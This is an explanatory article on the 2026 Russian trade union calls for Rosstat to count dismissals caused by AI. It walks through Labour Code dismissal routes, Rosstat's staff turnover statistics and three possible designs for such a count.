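# The call for Russia's statistics agency to count dismissals caused by AI

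## What Vostretsov asked for and who would have to act

In November 2026 Sergei Vostretsov, chairman of the Russian trade union association SOTSPROF, asked deputies of the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, to require the Federal State Statistics Service (Rosstat) to keep separate figures on workers dismissed because of artificial intelligence (AI). He wanted this because, he said, employers now disguise such cuts as ordinary procedures.

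"Disguise" could mean that an employer is hiding its motive, or that it is just using the procedures the law provides. Suppose a bank installs a chatbot and no longer needs twenty of its call-centre staff. It can cut the posts as a staff reduction, with notice and severance pay, or offer each worker a dismissal by agreement on negotiated terms. The paperwork may not mention the chatbot in either case. Eleonora Kavshar, who chairs the Duma's labour committee, said in late November that the Labour Code has no ground for dismissal because of AI, according to the Siberian news agency SIA.RU's *В ТК нет оснований для увольнения из-за ИИ* (2026). So even an employer with nothing to hide has to enter some other ground. A new entry in the statistics would help with that kind of employer, but much less with one that is concealing the reason, since the same employer would presumably be supplying the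 figures.

The request also covers only dismissals. The natural reading of "dismissed because of AI" is that the employer would have kept the worker had it not adopted AI. The twenty call-centre workers count on that reading. A colleague who keeps the job but loses half of its tasks to the chatbot does not count, and neither does a graduate whom the bank would otherwise have hired the following year.

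Rosstat is part of the executive branch. The Duma could pass a law requiring it to count dismissals caused by AI, or deputies could press the government to have it do so. Rosstat would then have to decide which dismissals qualify and ask employers about them, and employers would have to answer.

### The two union organisations

SOTSPROF was founded in 1989 outside the official Soviet trade unions. It is much smaller than the Federation of Independent Trade Unions of Russia (FNPR), the country's largest union federation, which formed in 1990 and inherited much of the structure of the Soviet trade unions. Vostretsov sat in the Duma from 2016 to 2021 for United Russia, the ruling party.

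In June 2026 Vostretsov wrote on his Telegram channel that the adoption of AI was not a threat but a powerful driver of the Russian economy, the regional news site Псковская Лента Новостей reported in *Сергей Вострецов* (2026). The article also gave a forecast by the labour minister, Anton Kotyakov, that faster adoption would create demand for another 250,000 specialists. By early December Vostretsov was calling for job guarantees, retraining and a say for unions before employers bring AI in, according to the same site's *Профсоюзы СОЦПРОФ призвали защитить работников при внедрении искусственного интеллекта*. He still accepted that AI would go on changing work, but objected to who bears the consequences. The December statement, as reported there, does not mention Rosstat or a separate count. It asks employers to tell staff in advance about planned AI and to assess the consequences for each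 workplace. This would produce some of the information a count needs, but inside the company and before any dismissal.

### The round table of 30 November

FNPR made a similar call at a Duma event that month. Kavshar, a member of the Liberal Democratic Party of Russia (LDPR), had announced the event at a press conference on 12 November, according to *В Госдуме обсудят влияние искусственного интеллекта на рынок труда* (2026) in parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. Her committee, which covers labour, social policy and veterans' affairs, was to hold a round table on 30 November on how AI affects the labour market. Such round tables gather views but do not adopt rules.

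Kavshar had already told the news agency RIA Novosti that Russians should not expect mass job cuts from AI, as Парламентская газета reported on 18 November in *Депутат Кавшар* (2026).

The press quoted two speakers from the round table, Kavshar and Nina Kuzmina, a deputy head of FNPR. Vostretsov does not appear in those accounts, and nothing connects his request to the event. Kuzmina said that unions consider it necessary to keep official statistics on how many people lose their jobs because of AI. She argued that without figures "it is impossible to plan retraining" or to help people adapt properly. SIA.RU carried the remark in a report on the event that it credited to the business daily Vedomosti.

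Infox.ru's *Российские профсоюзы не увидели в ИИ угрозы рабочим местам* ("Russian unions saw no threat to jobs in AI", 2026), which drew on the news agency Interfax, left out the call for statistics. It led with Kuzmina's estimate that AI could fully displace only about 1% of jobs. That estimate is compatible with the call, since someone who expects few outright job losses can still want to know where they fall, and Kuzmina expected young specialists to be hit hardest.

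Her reason for wanting the figures differs from Vostretsov's, and the difference would affect what they need to record. Exposing disguised cuts requires the correct cause of each dismissal, employer by employer. Planning retraining probably requires less certainty about individual cases but more detail about the workers' occupations, regions and perhaps ages. A single national total would be of little use for either purpose.

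### Replies so far

The reports from SIA.RU and Infox.ru contain no reply to Kuzmina from a deputy, the government or Rosstat. No reply to Vostretsov is known either.

The closest thing to a response was a general promise Kavshar made on the day of the round table. According to Коммерсантъ's *В Госдуме обсудили защиту трудящихся от искусственного интеллекта* (2026), she said deputies intend to follow how AI affects the labour market and workers' interests, and to react. Voters had been writing to the committee to ask whether their occupations would survive, whether they would have work and what it would pay. Kavshar said the aim was "not simply to determine the degree of AI's influence" but to work proactively and shape regulation. Even determining that influence would require data, and Коммерсантъ did not quote her on where the data would come from.

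That day, the Labour Ministry estimated that roughly a quarter of world employment is in occupations where generative AI can change how people do some of their tasks, as Ведомости reported in *Минтруд* (2026). The estimate covers the whole world and measures exposure, meaning what AI could technically do or change in a job. It does not count Russians who have lost their jobs.

The Duma passed a framework law on AI in the summer of 2026 that defines "artificial intelligence", "large foundation model", "developer" and other terms. Rosstat could perhaps use the first definition to tell employers which software to count. But the law has no provisions on AI's effect on the labour market, Коммерсантъ noted. Deputies who wanted to act on either union's request would have to add them.

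## How the Labour Code records a job cut linked to AI

Kavshar's statement that the Labour Code has no ground for dismissal because of AI is reassuring only in a narrow sense. A bank that buys a chatbot gains no new right to dismiss anyone, but it can already cut posts as a staff reduction for more or less any business reason. Russian courts generally leave the size and structure of the staff to the employer, and check whether the cut was real and the procedure correct. Kavshar herself said at the round table, as Парламентская газета reported, that many small and medium-sized businesses are counting on neural networks to trim their staffing tables and raise profits.

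Article 77 of the Labour Code lists eleven general grounds for ending a contract, including agreement, resignation, expiry and dismissal by the employer. Article 81 divides dismissal by the employer into specific cases, such as liquidation, staff reduction and absenteeism. None of these grounds or cases mentions AI or automation in ГАРАНТ's *Статья 72. Изменение определенных сторонами условий трудового договора* (2022), a Russian legal database text with the dismissal rules as amended up to 2017. Parliament has changed the Code many times since then, but КонсультантПлюс's *Основные изменения в трудовом законодательстве в 2026 году* (2026), a list of the year's changes as of 11 August, has nothing on AI either. The only change it lists to the employer's grounds for dismissal concerns theft and damage to property at work.

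An employer also cannot add the cause in its own words. Under Article 84.1, it must enter the ground and reason in the worker's employment record exactly as the Code or another federal law words them, with the article and paragraph number. A bank could not write "replaced by a chatbot" there, though the chatbot may well appear in the board's decision or in the internal order that changes the staffing table.

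### Staff reduction

Paragraph 2 of Article 81, which covers a reduction in headcount or posts, is the most natural ground for dismissal in these cases. It also places the most duties on the employer. A bank could, for example, openly cut twenty call-centre posts on this ground.

The bank must notify the workplace union in writing at least two months before the cuts begin. Article 82 extends this to three months if the decision could lead to a mass dismissal, as defined in industry or regional agreements. Before dismissing a union member, the bank must also take account of the union's reasoned opinion. It must notify the state employment service as well, as the Kostroma transport prosecutor's office explains in a note for the public, *Порядок увольнения работника по инициативе работодателя*. The union notice must report the decision to cut staff, but Article 82 does not require the bank to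 explain it, so AI appears in the notice only if the bank chooses to mention it.

Next the bank has to decide whom to dismiss. Under Article 179, workers with higher productivity and qualifications have priority to stay. Among equals, priority goes to people with two or more dependants, people whose families have no other earner, people injured while working for the same employer, and a few other groups. From 1 September 2026 the list also includes workers who have returned to the organisation after military service under mobilisation, according to КонсультантПлюс. According to the prosecutor's note, the bank cannot cut pregnant women, women with a child under three, or single mothers raising a child under sixteen or a disabled child under eighteen.

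The bank must offer each person on the list any vacancy in the same area that they are qualified and healthy enough to fill, including lower-ranking and worse-paid jobs. It can dismiss a worker only if it cannot transfer them, with their written consent, to another job. The bank must give each worker it dismisses at least two months' notice in person and have them sign for it, according to the Sarmanovo district administration in Tatarstan in *Порядок увольнения в связи с сокращением численности или штата работников*. If the worker agrees in writing, the bank can end the contract sooner, but it must then pay average earnings for the rest of the notice period. It cannot dismiss anyone on this ground while they are on sick leave or holiday.

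Under Article 178, the worker receives severance pay of one month's average earnings on leaving. If the worker is still without a job after that month, the employer also pays for the second month, or for the part of it before a new job starts. In exceptional cases, the employment service may grant a third month. The periods are longer in the Far North. The Constitutional Court has barred employers from paying less than average earnings because the month after dismissal has fewer working days, as the ombudsman for the Lipetsk region reported in *Конституционный суд запретил работодателям выплачивать выходное пособие ниже среднего заработка*. A dismissed worker, Valentina Kormush, had complained that public holidays in that month reduced her severance.

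If an employer makes a mistake at any of these steps, a court can find the dismissal unlawful and order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay average earnings for the whole period since the dismissal.

### What the other routes cost

The table compares the legal minimum for each route. In every case the employer also pays outstanding wages and compensation for unused holiday.

| Route | Articles | Minimum warning | Payment required on leaving |
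|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reduction | 81, 178–180 | Two months | One month's average earnings, and up to two more if the worker stays out of work |
| Dismissal by agreement | 78 | None | None, unless the parties negotiate one |
| Resignation | 80 | Two weeks, given by the worker | None |
| Refusal of changed terms | 74, 77 | Two months | Two weeks' average earnings |
| Expiry of a fixed-term contract | 79 | Three calendar days | None |

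Dismissal by agreement is probably the most attractive alternative for an employer that wants to act quickly and lawfully. Article 78 allows the two sides to end the contract at any time by agreement. The employer does not have to notify the union or the employment service, look for vacancies or compare workers. It can approach the people it would most like to lose, even those the preference rules might oblige it to keep in a staff reduction. A worker who has signed generally cannot back out without the employer's consent, which makes a later lawsuit less likely.

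Workers have reasons to sign too. Someone facing a staff reduction can expect two months' wages during the notice period and at least one month's severance, for a total of three to five months' pay. But the later payments stop when the worker finds a new job, so a person who expects to find one quickly may do better by taking two or three months' pay and leaving immediately. Not every agreement is therefore a staff reduction on worse terms, although a worker who does not know about Article 178 will find it hard to judge the offer.

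Resignation costs the employer the least. The worker gives two weeks' written notice, or less if the employer agrees, and receives no severance. Many people who resign from a firm that is adopting AI will have found something better. Others will have heard what is planned and prefer to leave early, but their resignations are recorded in the same way.

Only employers who hired on fixed-term contracts can use expiry, and the law limits when they may offer such contracts. Since 1 September 2026, a small business with up to 70 staff can agree a fixed term with a new worker without a special reason, as КонсультантПлюс notes. The usual ceiling had been 35. If such a firm installs AI during the contract, it can let the contract expire with three days' notice and without giving a reason.

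AI can also reduce the bank's staff in two less obvious ways. The bank may keep its support staff but expect them to supervise the chatbot, which some of them cannot learn to do. Article 81 allows the bank to dismiss those workers for insufficient qualifications, but only after a formal assessment by a panel that includes a union representative, and only if it has no other suitable work to offer them. Or the bank may hand its support work to a contractor that uses AI, and the workers may agree to move there. Their contracts with the bank then end under Article 77 as a transfer to another employer, so the records show them going straight from one job to another, even though the bank has fewer staff.

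### Whether AI counts as a technological change

Article 74 is the closest the Code comes to naming technology as a cause. It applies when the employer cannot keep the agreed terms of a contract because organisational or technological working conditions have changed. The article lists changes in equipment and production technology, structural reorganisation of production, and "other reasons". The employer may then change the terms, except the worker's job function, without the worker's consent. If the worker refuses the new terms and also refuses any other jobs the employer has to offer, or there are none, the contract ends under paragraph 7 of Article 77.

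An AI system that answers customers seems to fit this wording, because it changes how the firm provides its service and the list of reasons is open-ended. Legal scholars tend to agree. Irina Filipova, a labour lawyer at Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod, writes in *Трудовое право: вызовы информационного общества* that the use of software and robotics changes how hired labour is organised, which would bring AI under the organisational half of the article too. *Совершенствование трудового законодательства в сфере защиты прав граждан от безработицы* (2026), by Marina Trapeznikova, Olga Shart and Artyom Yashenkov of the state fire service's university in St Petersburg, treats Article 74 as the key Russian rule for adapting employment to technological change, including AI.

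Trapeznikova and colleagues mostly assume that the article covers AI, and they cite no court ruling on the point. Under the Supreme Court's general test, set out in its 2004 guidance to judges on the Labour Code, the employer must prove that the new terms result from a change in organisational or technological conditions. AI probably qualifies as such a change, but the employer still has to connect it to the particular term it wants to alter. If a chatbot takes over all the night-time queries, the bank has a good argument for moving its night staff to the day shift. If the bank lowers everyone's pay because the chatbot has made the work easier, it would have to show why the old pay could not continue, and courts have often refused to accept a wish to save money as a technological reason.

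Article 74 lets an employer change the conditions of a job that continues to exist, but it doesn't let the employer abolish the post or, because of the exception for job function, turn a support agent into a salesperson without consent. The bank therefore has to use staff reduction for the twenty call-centre workers whose posts disappear, or get them to leave in some other way. Trapeznikova and colleagues partly blur the distinction between changing a job and abolishing it when they discuss Article 74 as protection for workers who lose their jobs to automation. Article 74 may not apply at all when a firm just gives its staff a new tool, since Article 72.1 lets the firm assign someone to a different machine without consent as long as the contract terms stay the same.

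When Article 74 applies, it leaves better documentation than any other route to dismissal. The employer must give the worker two months' written notice of the changes and the reasons for them. The employer has good reason to name the AI system in that notice, because it may later have to prove in court that technology made the change necessary. But the final entry in the employment record shows only that the worker refused to continue because the terms had changed, as it would if the worker had refused a new shift pattern after a merger.

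Under Article 74, if a technological change could cause a mass dismissal, the employer may put staff on part-time hours for up to six months to save jobs, after considering the union's opinion. A worker who refuses the shorter hours is dismissed under paragraph 2 of Article 81, which covers staff reduction, with the severance and other guarantees that go with it. The dismissal is recorded as a staff reduction even though the employer had offered to keep the worker on for fewer hours.

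Trapeznikova and colleagues want to change the article. They object that it does not require employers to retrain workers and offers nothing to those who cannot adapt. They also complain that it lacks clear notice periods, although it already sets two months. They propose extending the notice to four to six months where technology replaces labour on a large scale. Employers would draw up and pay for training plans for workers whose posts are due for automation, and companies that automate heavily would pay into a retraining fund. They do not discuss statistics, but an employer could hardly write such a plan without listing the posts it expects AI to take over, and the Code does not currently require such a list.

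### An invented example: 60 of 200 posts

In this invented example, a company has 200 customer-support posts, 185 filled and 15 vacant. It installs an AI system that handles routine queries and decides it now needs only 140 posts.

The company first leaves the 15 vacancies unfilled. It then offers its support staff two months' pay to leave by agreement, and 20 accept. Another 10 resign over the same period. That leaves 15 people too many, and the company dismisses them through a staff reduction, with the notices and severance described above.

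In total, 60 posts have gone and 45 people have left. The records list 15 staff reductions, 20 dismissals by agreement and 10 resignations, with no mention of AI in any entry. They contain nothing for the 15 vacant posts. A count of staff reductions alone would cover a quarter of the lost posts and a third of the departures.

A company might choose this mix because it costs less. Putting all 45 people through a staff reduction would have cost 135 to 225 months' pay, made up of 90 in wages during the notice periods and 45 to 135 in severance, depending on how quickly people found work. The mix costs 90 to 120 months' pay. Notice wages account for 30 months for the staff reductions and 5 for the resignations, severance for the 15 people made redundant adds 15 to 45, and the agreements add 40. The comparison assumes that people who sign an agreement leave at once. It also counts notice wages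 as a pure cost, which is fair only if the AI system is already doing the work. The upper figures are unlikely, since they require everyone made redundant to qualify for the exceptional third month of severance.

The mix may also save time. If the agreement covering the company's industry counted, say, 30 staff reductions in a month as a mass dismissal, the company would have to give the union three months' notice to cut all 45 people at once, but only two months' notice to cut 15.

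The 15 staff reductions and 20 agreements count as dismissals caused by AI. The 15 vacancies do not, because nobody lost a job. The 10 resignations are harder to classify. The Russian word for dismissal, *увольнение*, covers people who resign as well as people the employer removes, so the definition does not exclude them. If 4 of the 10 already had other jobs lined up and would have left anyway, and the other 6 left because they expected the job cuts, the total is 41. The company's managers might be able to work that out if they knew their staff well. Nobody could work it out from the dismissal grounds, which are what employers have to hand when they fill in forms such as Rosstat's quarterly turnover return.

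The number of staff reductions would also fail to give even a rough estimate of AI-caused dismissals. In this company, the estimate would be 15, while the true number is 41. In a company that cut 15 posts because its sales had collapsed, the estimate would also be 15, while the true number would be zero.

### What "disguised" covers

Vostretsov's word fits some of the departures from the invented company much better than others.

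The word fits the 15 staff reductions badly, and "unrecorded" would be more accurate. The company used the legal ground that matches what happened, told the union and paid severance. AI is missing from the record only because Article 84.1 provides no place to record it.

Whether the company deceived the workers who signed the 20 agreements depends on what it told them. If it explained that the AI system was taking over their posts, and they compared the offer with what they would receive in a staff reduction, then nobody deceived them and the law allows the arrangement. If managers concealed the plan from them and presented the offer as a favour, the workers bargained without knowing that severance was the alternative, and a national statistic published months later would do little for them.

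An employer can cut a job by pressuring the worker to resign. A manager might tell a support agent to sign a resignation letter or face a bad reference. The decision is the employer's but is recorded on paper as the worker's, and the worker loses the notice period and severance. Under the Supreme Court's 2004 guidance, a resignation is valid only if it is voluntary, but a worker who claims that the employer forced it has to prove this. Many workers probably could not, because such conversations often take place without witnesses.

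Article 80 gives some protection here. A worker can withdraw a resignation at any time during the two-week notice period, unless the employer has already invited a replacement in writing whom it cannot legally turn away. An employer that is abolishing the post will rarely have invited anyone, so a withdrawal should normally succeed. Workers lose this protection if they agree to leave the same day, which gives an employer applying pressure an obvious reason to suggest a same-day departure.

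The 15 vacancies involved no dismissals, so the company has none to disguise. Much of the adjustment in Russia may happen this way. The job site SuperJob has described employers who did not replace people who left, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Эксперты* (2026).

Vostretsov's word describes a real abuse, but in this example it applies to at most the 10 resignations and some of the agreements. Stricter enforcement against forced resignations would move some of those cases into the staff-reduction column and get the workers their severance, but the records still would not show AI's role.

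The dismissal grounds could record AI as the cause of a job cut only if the law changed. The Duma could add AI as a ground, since Article 81 allows for further cases set by the Code or other federal laws. But employers choose between grounds partly by cost. If the new ground carried the same notice and severance as a staff reduction, they would have the same reasons as now to prefer agreements and resignations. If it were cheaper, they would have a reason to blame AI for unrelated cuts. The new ground would also give employers an explicit right to dismiss people because of AI, which a trade union leader would presumably oppose. A separate question on a statistical form would avoid that problem because it would leave the dismissal grounds unchanged.

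## How Rosstat counts dismissals and what a new entry would require

The obvious place for a question about AI is form P-4 (NZ), the quarterly staff turnover return. Employers use it to tell Rosstat how many people they hired and how many left, sorted by a few broad reasons for leaving. Rosstat's published counts of staff reductions come from this form.

### Who files the return

Under the 2024 rules, every legal entity with more than 15 staff, except small businesses, must file quarterly reports, as Rosstat's Tyumen office explained to employers in *О порядке заполнения и предоставления отчетов*. The staff count includes people working there as a second job and people on civil-law contracts. Employers file between the 1st and the 8th of the month after the quarter ends. Rosstat's 2026 tables still leave out small businesses.

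Small businesses do not file the turnover return, which is a large omission. In its monthly report on the economy, Rosstat (Росстат, 2026) treats a company as small if it has up to 100 staff and had an income of up to 800 million roubles in the previous year. A software firm with 90 staff and an income of 400 million roubles could replace 40 employees with AI, and none of them would appear on a return. A state clinic of the same size has to file because it is not a business.

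A rough estimate from Rosstat's own figures is that the return covers slightly less than half of people in work. The 2.06 million people who left their jobs in the first quarter of 2026 were 5.9% of the staff of the organisations that file it, which implies about 35 million workers. The unemployment figures for April (1.7 million people, or 2.2% of the labour force) imply about 75 million people in work.

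It also misses some people who work for the organisations that file. Rosstat calculates departures for "listed" staff, meaning people with an employment contract. In March 2026, people on civil-law contracts filled 322,100 of the 1.18 million jobs in finance and insurance, and 935,800 of the 2.9 million in retail. Ending such a contract is not a dismissal under the Labour Code. *Layoffs Rise in Russia*, a summary by the Free Russia Forum, a Russian opposition group abroad, reports that Igor Polyakov of the Center for Macroeconomic Analysis and Short-Term Forecasting thinks companies may be moving employees onto these contracts before laying them off. In that case the return would show the worker leaving a staff job, probably by agreement or resignation, but not the later layoff.

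### What employers report

Rosstat sorts departures into four groups: resignation, dismissal by agreement, staff reduction, and "other reasons". The last group covers every other ground in the Labour Code, from expired contracts to absenteeism. It includes workers who refused new terms after a technological change, although their paperwork is the most likely to mention AI.

The invented company that cut 60 support posts would report its 45 departures across the first three groups. Employers also report how many vacancies they need to fill. The company would have included its 15 empty posts in that figure one quarter and left them out the next, with no explanation.

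### The Ivanovo bulletin

Rosstat's regional offices publish regional results. In Ivanovo, a textile region north-east of Moscow, the organisations that file have about 155,000 listed staff. Rosstat's *Неполная занятость и движение работников организаций Ивановской области в IV квартале 2025* (2026) reports that 8,700 of them left in the fourth quarter of 2025, a departure rate of 5.6%. About 7,100 people resigned, and about 1,500 left by agreement or for other reasons.

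Staff reductions are very few. The main table shows them as 0.1 thousand people and 0.0% of listed staff. A later chart shows them as 0.8% of those who left, or about 70 people, which rounds to 0.1 thousand and to 0.0% of the 155,000 listed staff.

The two percentages have different denominators and are easy to confuse. The bulletin's own commentary says that people who resigned made up the largest share of leavers, "4.5%", but that figure is their share of listed staff. Their share of leavers was 81.5%. Rosstat's national table gives each reason as a share of leavers, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those in Ivanovo's main table.

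Many cells in the Ivanovo table are blank. The law on official statistics requires Rosstat to withhold any figure that would reveal a single organisation's data. In information and communications, for example, the bulletin gives staff reductions as 0.2% of listed staff but withholds the number of people. If AI had caused one in ten of Ivanovo's staff reductions, a new line would cover about seven people spread over several industries. Rosstat could probably publish little more than the regional total, which would not be enough for the retraining plans Kuzmina has in mind.

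The bulletin came out on 3 March 2026, about two months after the quarter ended. The next one, Росстат's *Неполная занятость и движение работников организаций Ивановской области в I квартале 2026* (2026), is dated 29 May, a similar delay. Someone who lost a job in early January would have appeared in the figures almost five months later.

### The national figures

Free Russia Forum, citing Rosstat's economic report for January 2026, reports 32,600 staff reductions in the fourth quarter of 2025, against 20,500 a year earlier. The numbers are at least consistent with each other. The rise is 59%, as stated, and the four quarters of 2025 add up to 107,600, which fits the "more than 100,000" that the summary credits to the news site Business-Gazeta. For the first quarter of 2026, the agency itself gives a figure of 38,900 in its report for January to April (Росстат, 2026).

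| Quarter | Staff reductions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 20,500 | Free Russia Forum, citing Rosstat |
| Q1 2025 | 21,800 | Free Russia Forum, citing Business-Gazeta |
| Q2 2025 | 23,700 | Free Russia Forum, citing Business-Gazeta |
| Q3 2025 | 29,500 | Free Russia Forum, citing Business-Gazeta |
| Q4 2025 | 32,600 | Free Russia Forum, citing Rosstat |
| Q1 2026 | 38,900 | Росстат |

Staff reductions rose by 78% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but they were still only 1.9% of all departures that quarter and affected roughly one listed worker in 900. There were 1.67 million resignations. Dismissals by agreement came to at least 142,000, more than three times the number of staff reductions.

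People are also leaving their jobs less often overall. According to an analysis by the consultancy FinExpertiza, which Lenta.ru reported in *Россияне стали реже увольняться* (2026), 2.5 million people left large and medium-sized organisations in the second quarter of 2026. That was 4% fewer than before and the lowest number since 2020. Hiring also fell, by 3% to 2.3 million.

### Why the rise says nothing about AI

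The 78% rise in staff reductions came while companies were adopting AI, but it is weak evidence that AI is costing Russians their jobs. The return has no field for the cause of a reduction, and the breakdown by industry points mostly to other explanations.

Public administration, a category that also covers defence and social insurance, had 11,800 staff reductions in the first quarter of 2026, about 30% of the national total. It had 4,900 in the previous quarter, according to Free Russia Forum. That is an increase of 6,900, while the national total rose by 6,300, so reductions in all other sectors combined fell slightly. AI could have displaced some officials, but a reorganisation of government offices alone could produce an increase like this.

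Staff reductions accounted for 7.4% of departures among makers of cement, glass, bricks and similar products, about four times the national share. The industry's turnover in January to April was 15.5% lower than a year earlier, and housing completions were down 24%. Weak demand for building materials seems enough to explain the high share of staff reductions.

Information and communications, where AI might be expected to have an early effect, had only about 800 staff reductions, or 1.1% of departures. Finance and insurance had about 900. Employers in these industries may also be cutting jobs because of AI in ways that are not counted as staff reductions. Nearly a third of the people who left information and communications left by agreement or for "other reasons", compared with 17% nationally. The industry table combines these two categories, so the difference could reflect negotiated job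 cuts, or just more fixed-term contracts and transfers between related companies.

The wider economy was weak as well. In the first quarter, GDP was 0.2% lower than a year earlier and fixed investment was 14.3% lower. The Moscow Times' *Russian Companies Freeze Hiring as Demand Cools, Central Bank Says* (2026) reported that 64% of companies in a Central Bank survey planned no change in their staff numbers in 2026 and cited subdued demand.

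The count can also change when employers change how they cut jobs. If the 20 people who signed agreements at the invented company had refused, the company would probably have made them redundant, and its staff reductions would have risen from 15 to 35 even though the number of posts lost to AI would have been the same.

### Other official sources

Four other sources hold some of the missing information, or could.

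**Employers' notices to the employment service.** Small firms have to send these notices too, and Rostrud, the federal labour and employment service, adds them up. On 1 April 2026 they covered 105,147 workers, up from 73,572 in June 2025, according to PravdaReport's *Russia Faces Rising Layoffs* (2026), which relayed a Vedomosti report.

That figure is much higher than Rosstat's 38,900, but the two measure different things. Rostrud counts people due to lose their jobs on a given date, while Rosstat counts those who actually left during a quarter, excluding small businesses. Some people covered by the notices will move to another post, sign an agreement or find work before the dismissal date. A question about AI on the notice would be answered before workers are dismissed, when retraining is most useful, but it would miss every employer that avoids a formal staff reduction.

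The Social Fund, which pays state pensions and benefits, keeps an electronic record of each worker's jobs. Employers, including small firms, must report a dismissal to it by the working day after the order, citing the article and paragraph of the Labour Code. The report also includes a code for the worker's occupation, which the turnover return lacks.

These records are probably the best existing source on how Russians leave their jobs. Rosstat could use them to count, for example, how many call-centre operators in each region left by agreement each month, and to see whether they soon started other jobs. But the only reason recorded for each dismissal is its legal ground, so these records don't show whether AI was the cause either.

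For its labour force survey, Rosstat interviews a sample of households every month to estimate employment and unemployment. Interviewers can reach people who worked for small firms or informally, and they can ask the worker instead of the employer. Only about 27% of the unemployed look for work through the employment service, so the survey also covers many people who don't use it.

The difficulty is sample size. Suppose interviewers reached 70,000 people aged 15 and over in a month. With unemployment at 2.2%, fewer than 1,000 of them would be unemployed. If 1% of those had lost a job because of AI, Rosstat would be basing a national estimate on about ten people. Pooling a year of interviews would help, but not enough to produce reliable figures for most regions or occupations. Workers also may not know why their job was cut.

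Rosstat asks organisations each year, on form 3-inform, which digital technologies they use, including AI. The answers show which organisations have adopted AI but not what happened to their staff.

Rosstat could get further by combining this survey with the turnover return, since it can identify the same organisation in both. It could then compare departures at firms that started using AI with departures at similar firms that did not, without asking employers anything new. A plain comparison would mislead, because firms that adopt AI may already be growing faster or be in more trouble than others. The economist Larisa Smirnykh addressed this problem in *Искусственный интеллект на предприятиях России* (2025), which used a representative survey of Russian enterprises from 2022 and 2023 and statistical methods that allow for firms choosing whether to adopt AI. A similar analysis by Rosstat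 would estimate AI's average effect on staff numbers, but it would not produce the list or count of dismissed people that the unions asked for.

### How Rosstat would add an indicator

The main law, Federal Law 282-FZ of 2007 on official statistics, sets the general rules, including confidentiality and employers' duty to supply data, and leaves the choice of individual indicators mostly to the executive branch. Adding a new line to the turnover return would take roughly three steps.

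1. Rosstat settles the method. It has to define an AI-caused dismissal, decide which software counts as AI, and say what an employer should do when AI was one of several reasons. Rosstat approves its methodologies by its own orders, as it did for retail trade in May 2025.
2. The government amends the federal plan of statistical work, which lists the statistics that federal agencies produce, how often and in what detail.
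3. Rosstat approves the new form and the instructions for filling it in, also by order.

The third step largely determines the timing. Rosstat approved the 2024 return on 31 July 2023, five months before the year began. On the same timetable, it would already have settled the 2027 forms by the time Vostretsov made his request, so the 2028 return would ordinarily be the first that could include the new entry. Employers would file the first figures in April 2028, and Rosstat would publish them around the end of May. Rosstat can change a form sooner if the government wants it to, but employers would then have less time to start recording the reason for each departure.

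Deputies can influence this process by sending a formal inquiry or by passing a law. The government or Rosstat must answer an inquiry but need not act on it. A law also needs the approval of the upper house and the president's signature, and if it required federal spending, the government would first have to give its opinion on the bill. The law could name the indicator and set a date for it, but Rosstat would almost certainly still decide the definition, questions and instructions, which matter more in a count like this than the decision to have one.

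Small businesses would need a separate arrangement, because a 2008 government decree sets the procedure for sample surveys of small and medium-sized firms. A law that only added a line to the turnover return would leave small businesses out.

Employers are obliged to answer every question on an official form. Rosstat's regional offices opened 34,764 administrative cases in 2025, presumably mostly over late or missing data. Rosstat can therefore probably get employers to return the form, but it would find it harder to ensure that their answers about AI are true.

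### Three ways to design the count

The new entry could be a line on the turnover return, a code in the Social Fund's employment records, or a periodic survey of employers.

| Design | Coverage | Burden on employers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line on the return | About 35 million staff, no small businesses | One more number each quarter, usually zero | About two months after the quarter |
| Code in employment records | Nearly all employees, including those of small firms | One more entry for every dismissal | Days for the data, perhaps a month or two for statistics |
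| Periodic survey | A sample, which can include small firms | Several questions, for selected firms only | Several months, and perhaps only once a year |

**A line on the return** is the simplest of these and the closest to what the unions asked for. Its value would depend heavily on where Rosstat put it. If the line read "of whom, because of AI" and stood under staff reductions, the invented company could enter at most 15 people. Under total departures, it could enter all 41 AI-caused dismissals. The second version is clearly better but takes more work, because a company has a decision on file explaining why it cut a post, while someone in the personnel department would have to guess why a worker resigned.

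The line would also miss small firms. Smirnykh found that AI reduced staff numbers in small and large enterprises and raised them in medium-sized ones, according to *Artificial Intelligence Transforms Employment in Russian Companies*, a summary by Smirnykh's university, the Higher School of Economics. If that pattern still holds, the return would leave out one of the two groups of firms where jobs are disappearing.

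**A code in employment records** would have the widest coverage and the most detail. It would be recorded alongside the worker's occupation and region, so it would suit Kuzmina's purpose best. It would need a separate field because the Labour Code fixes the wording of the dismissal ground. The Social Fund sets the reporting form, but deputies might need to amend the Labour Code to make the new field compulsory.

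Every employer would have to consider whether AI was the cause of each dismissal. Large and medium-sized organisations alone have more than 2 million departures a quarter, and AI will have nothing to do with most of them. Personnel staff who enter "no" hundreds of times may well stop thinking about the question. The code could also harm workers if it is visible in the record they show to their next employer. Few people applying for a support job would want the employer to see that software had replaced them in their last one. The Social Fund could avoid this by leaving the field out of the version that workers receive, but then workers could not correct errors in it.

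**A periodic survey** would not give an exact count, but managers could report how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of AI and how many graduates they had decided not to hire, as well as how many people they had dismissed. The other two designs cannot capture any of those unfilled posts.

Rosstat could build on surveys it already runs. *Тенденции в динамике занятости в отраслях экономики России* (Lola, Asoskov and Usov, 2026) draws on its monthly and quarterly surveys of managers at about 25,000 organisations. The survey of service companies includes small firms, though not the very smallest. These surveys mostly record whether something went up or down, so Rosstat would have to add a question about how many people were dismissed. The Labour Ministry's research institute has already surveyed several thousand companies that use AI, and it presented the results in May 2026 (Российская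 газета, *ИИ готовит почву для увольнений*, 2026).

Such a survey could support a national figure but not much regional detail. If 1% of 25,000 organisations had cut staff because of AI, that would be 250 organisations, or about three for each region. Rosstat could sample more companies that use AI, but it would first need to identify them. The institute put the share of companies using AI at 5–6%, while according to HSE's summary, nearly a third of companies reported using it in 2023. The gap probably reflects differences in what each survey counted as AI and which firms it covered more than any real change.

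None of the three designs would identify the employers responsible for disguised cuts, although Vostretsov's complaint seems to call for this. The confidentiality rule that leaves blanks in the Ivanovo table would prevent Rosstat from naming a company even if the company had reported honestly. Finding disguised dismissals is a job for labour inspectors and courts, who can examine a single employer's documents.

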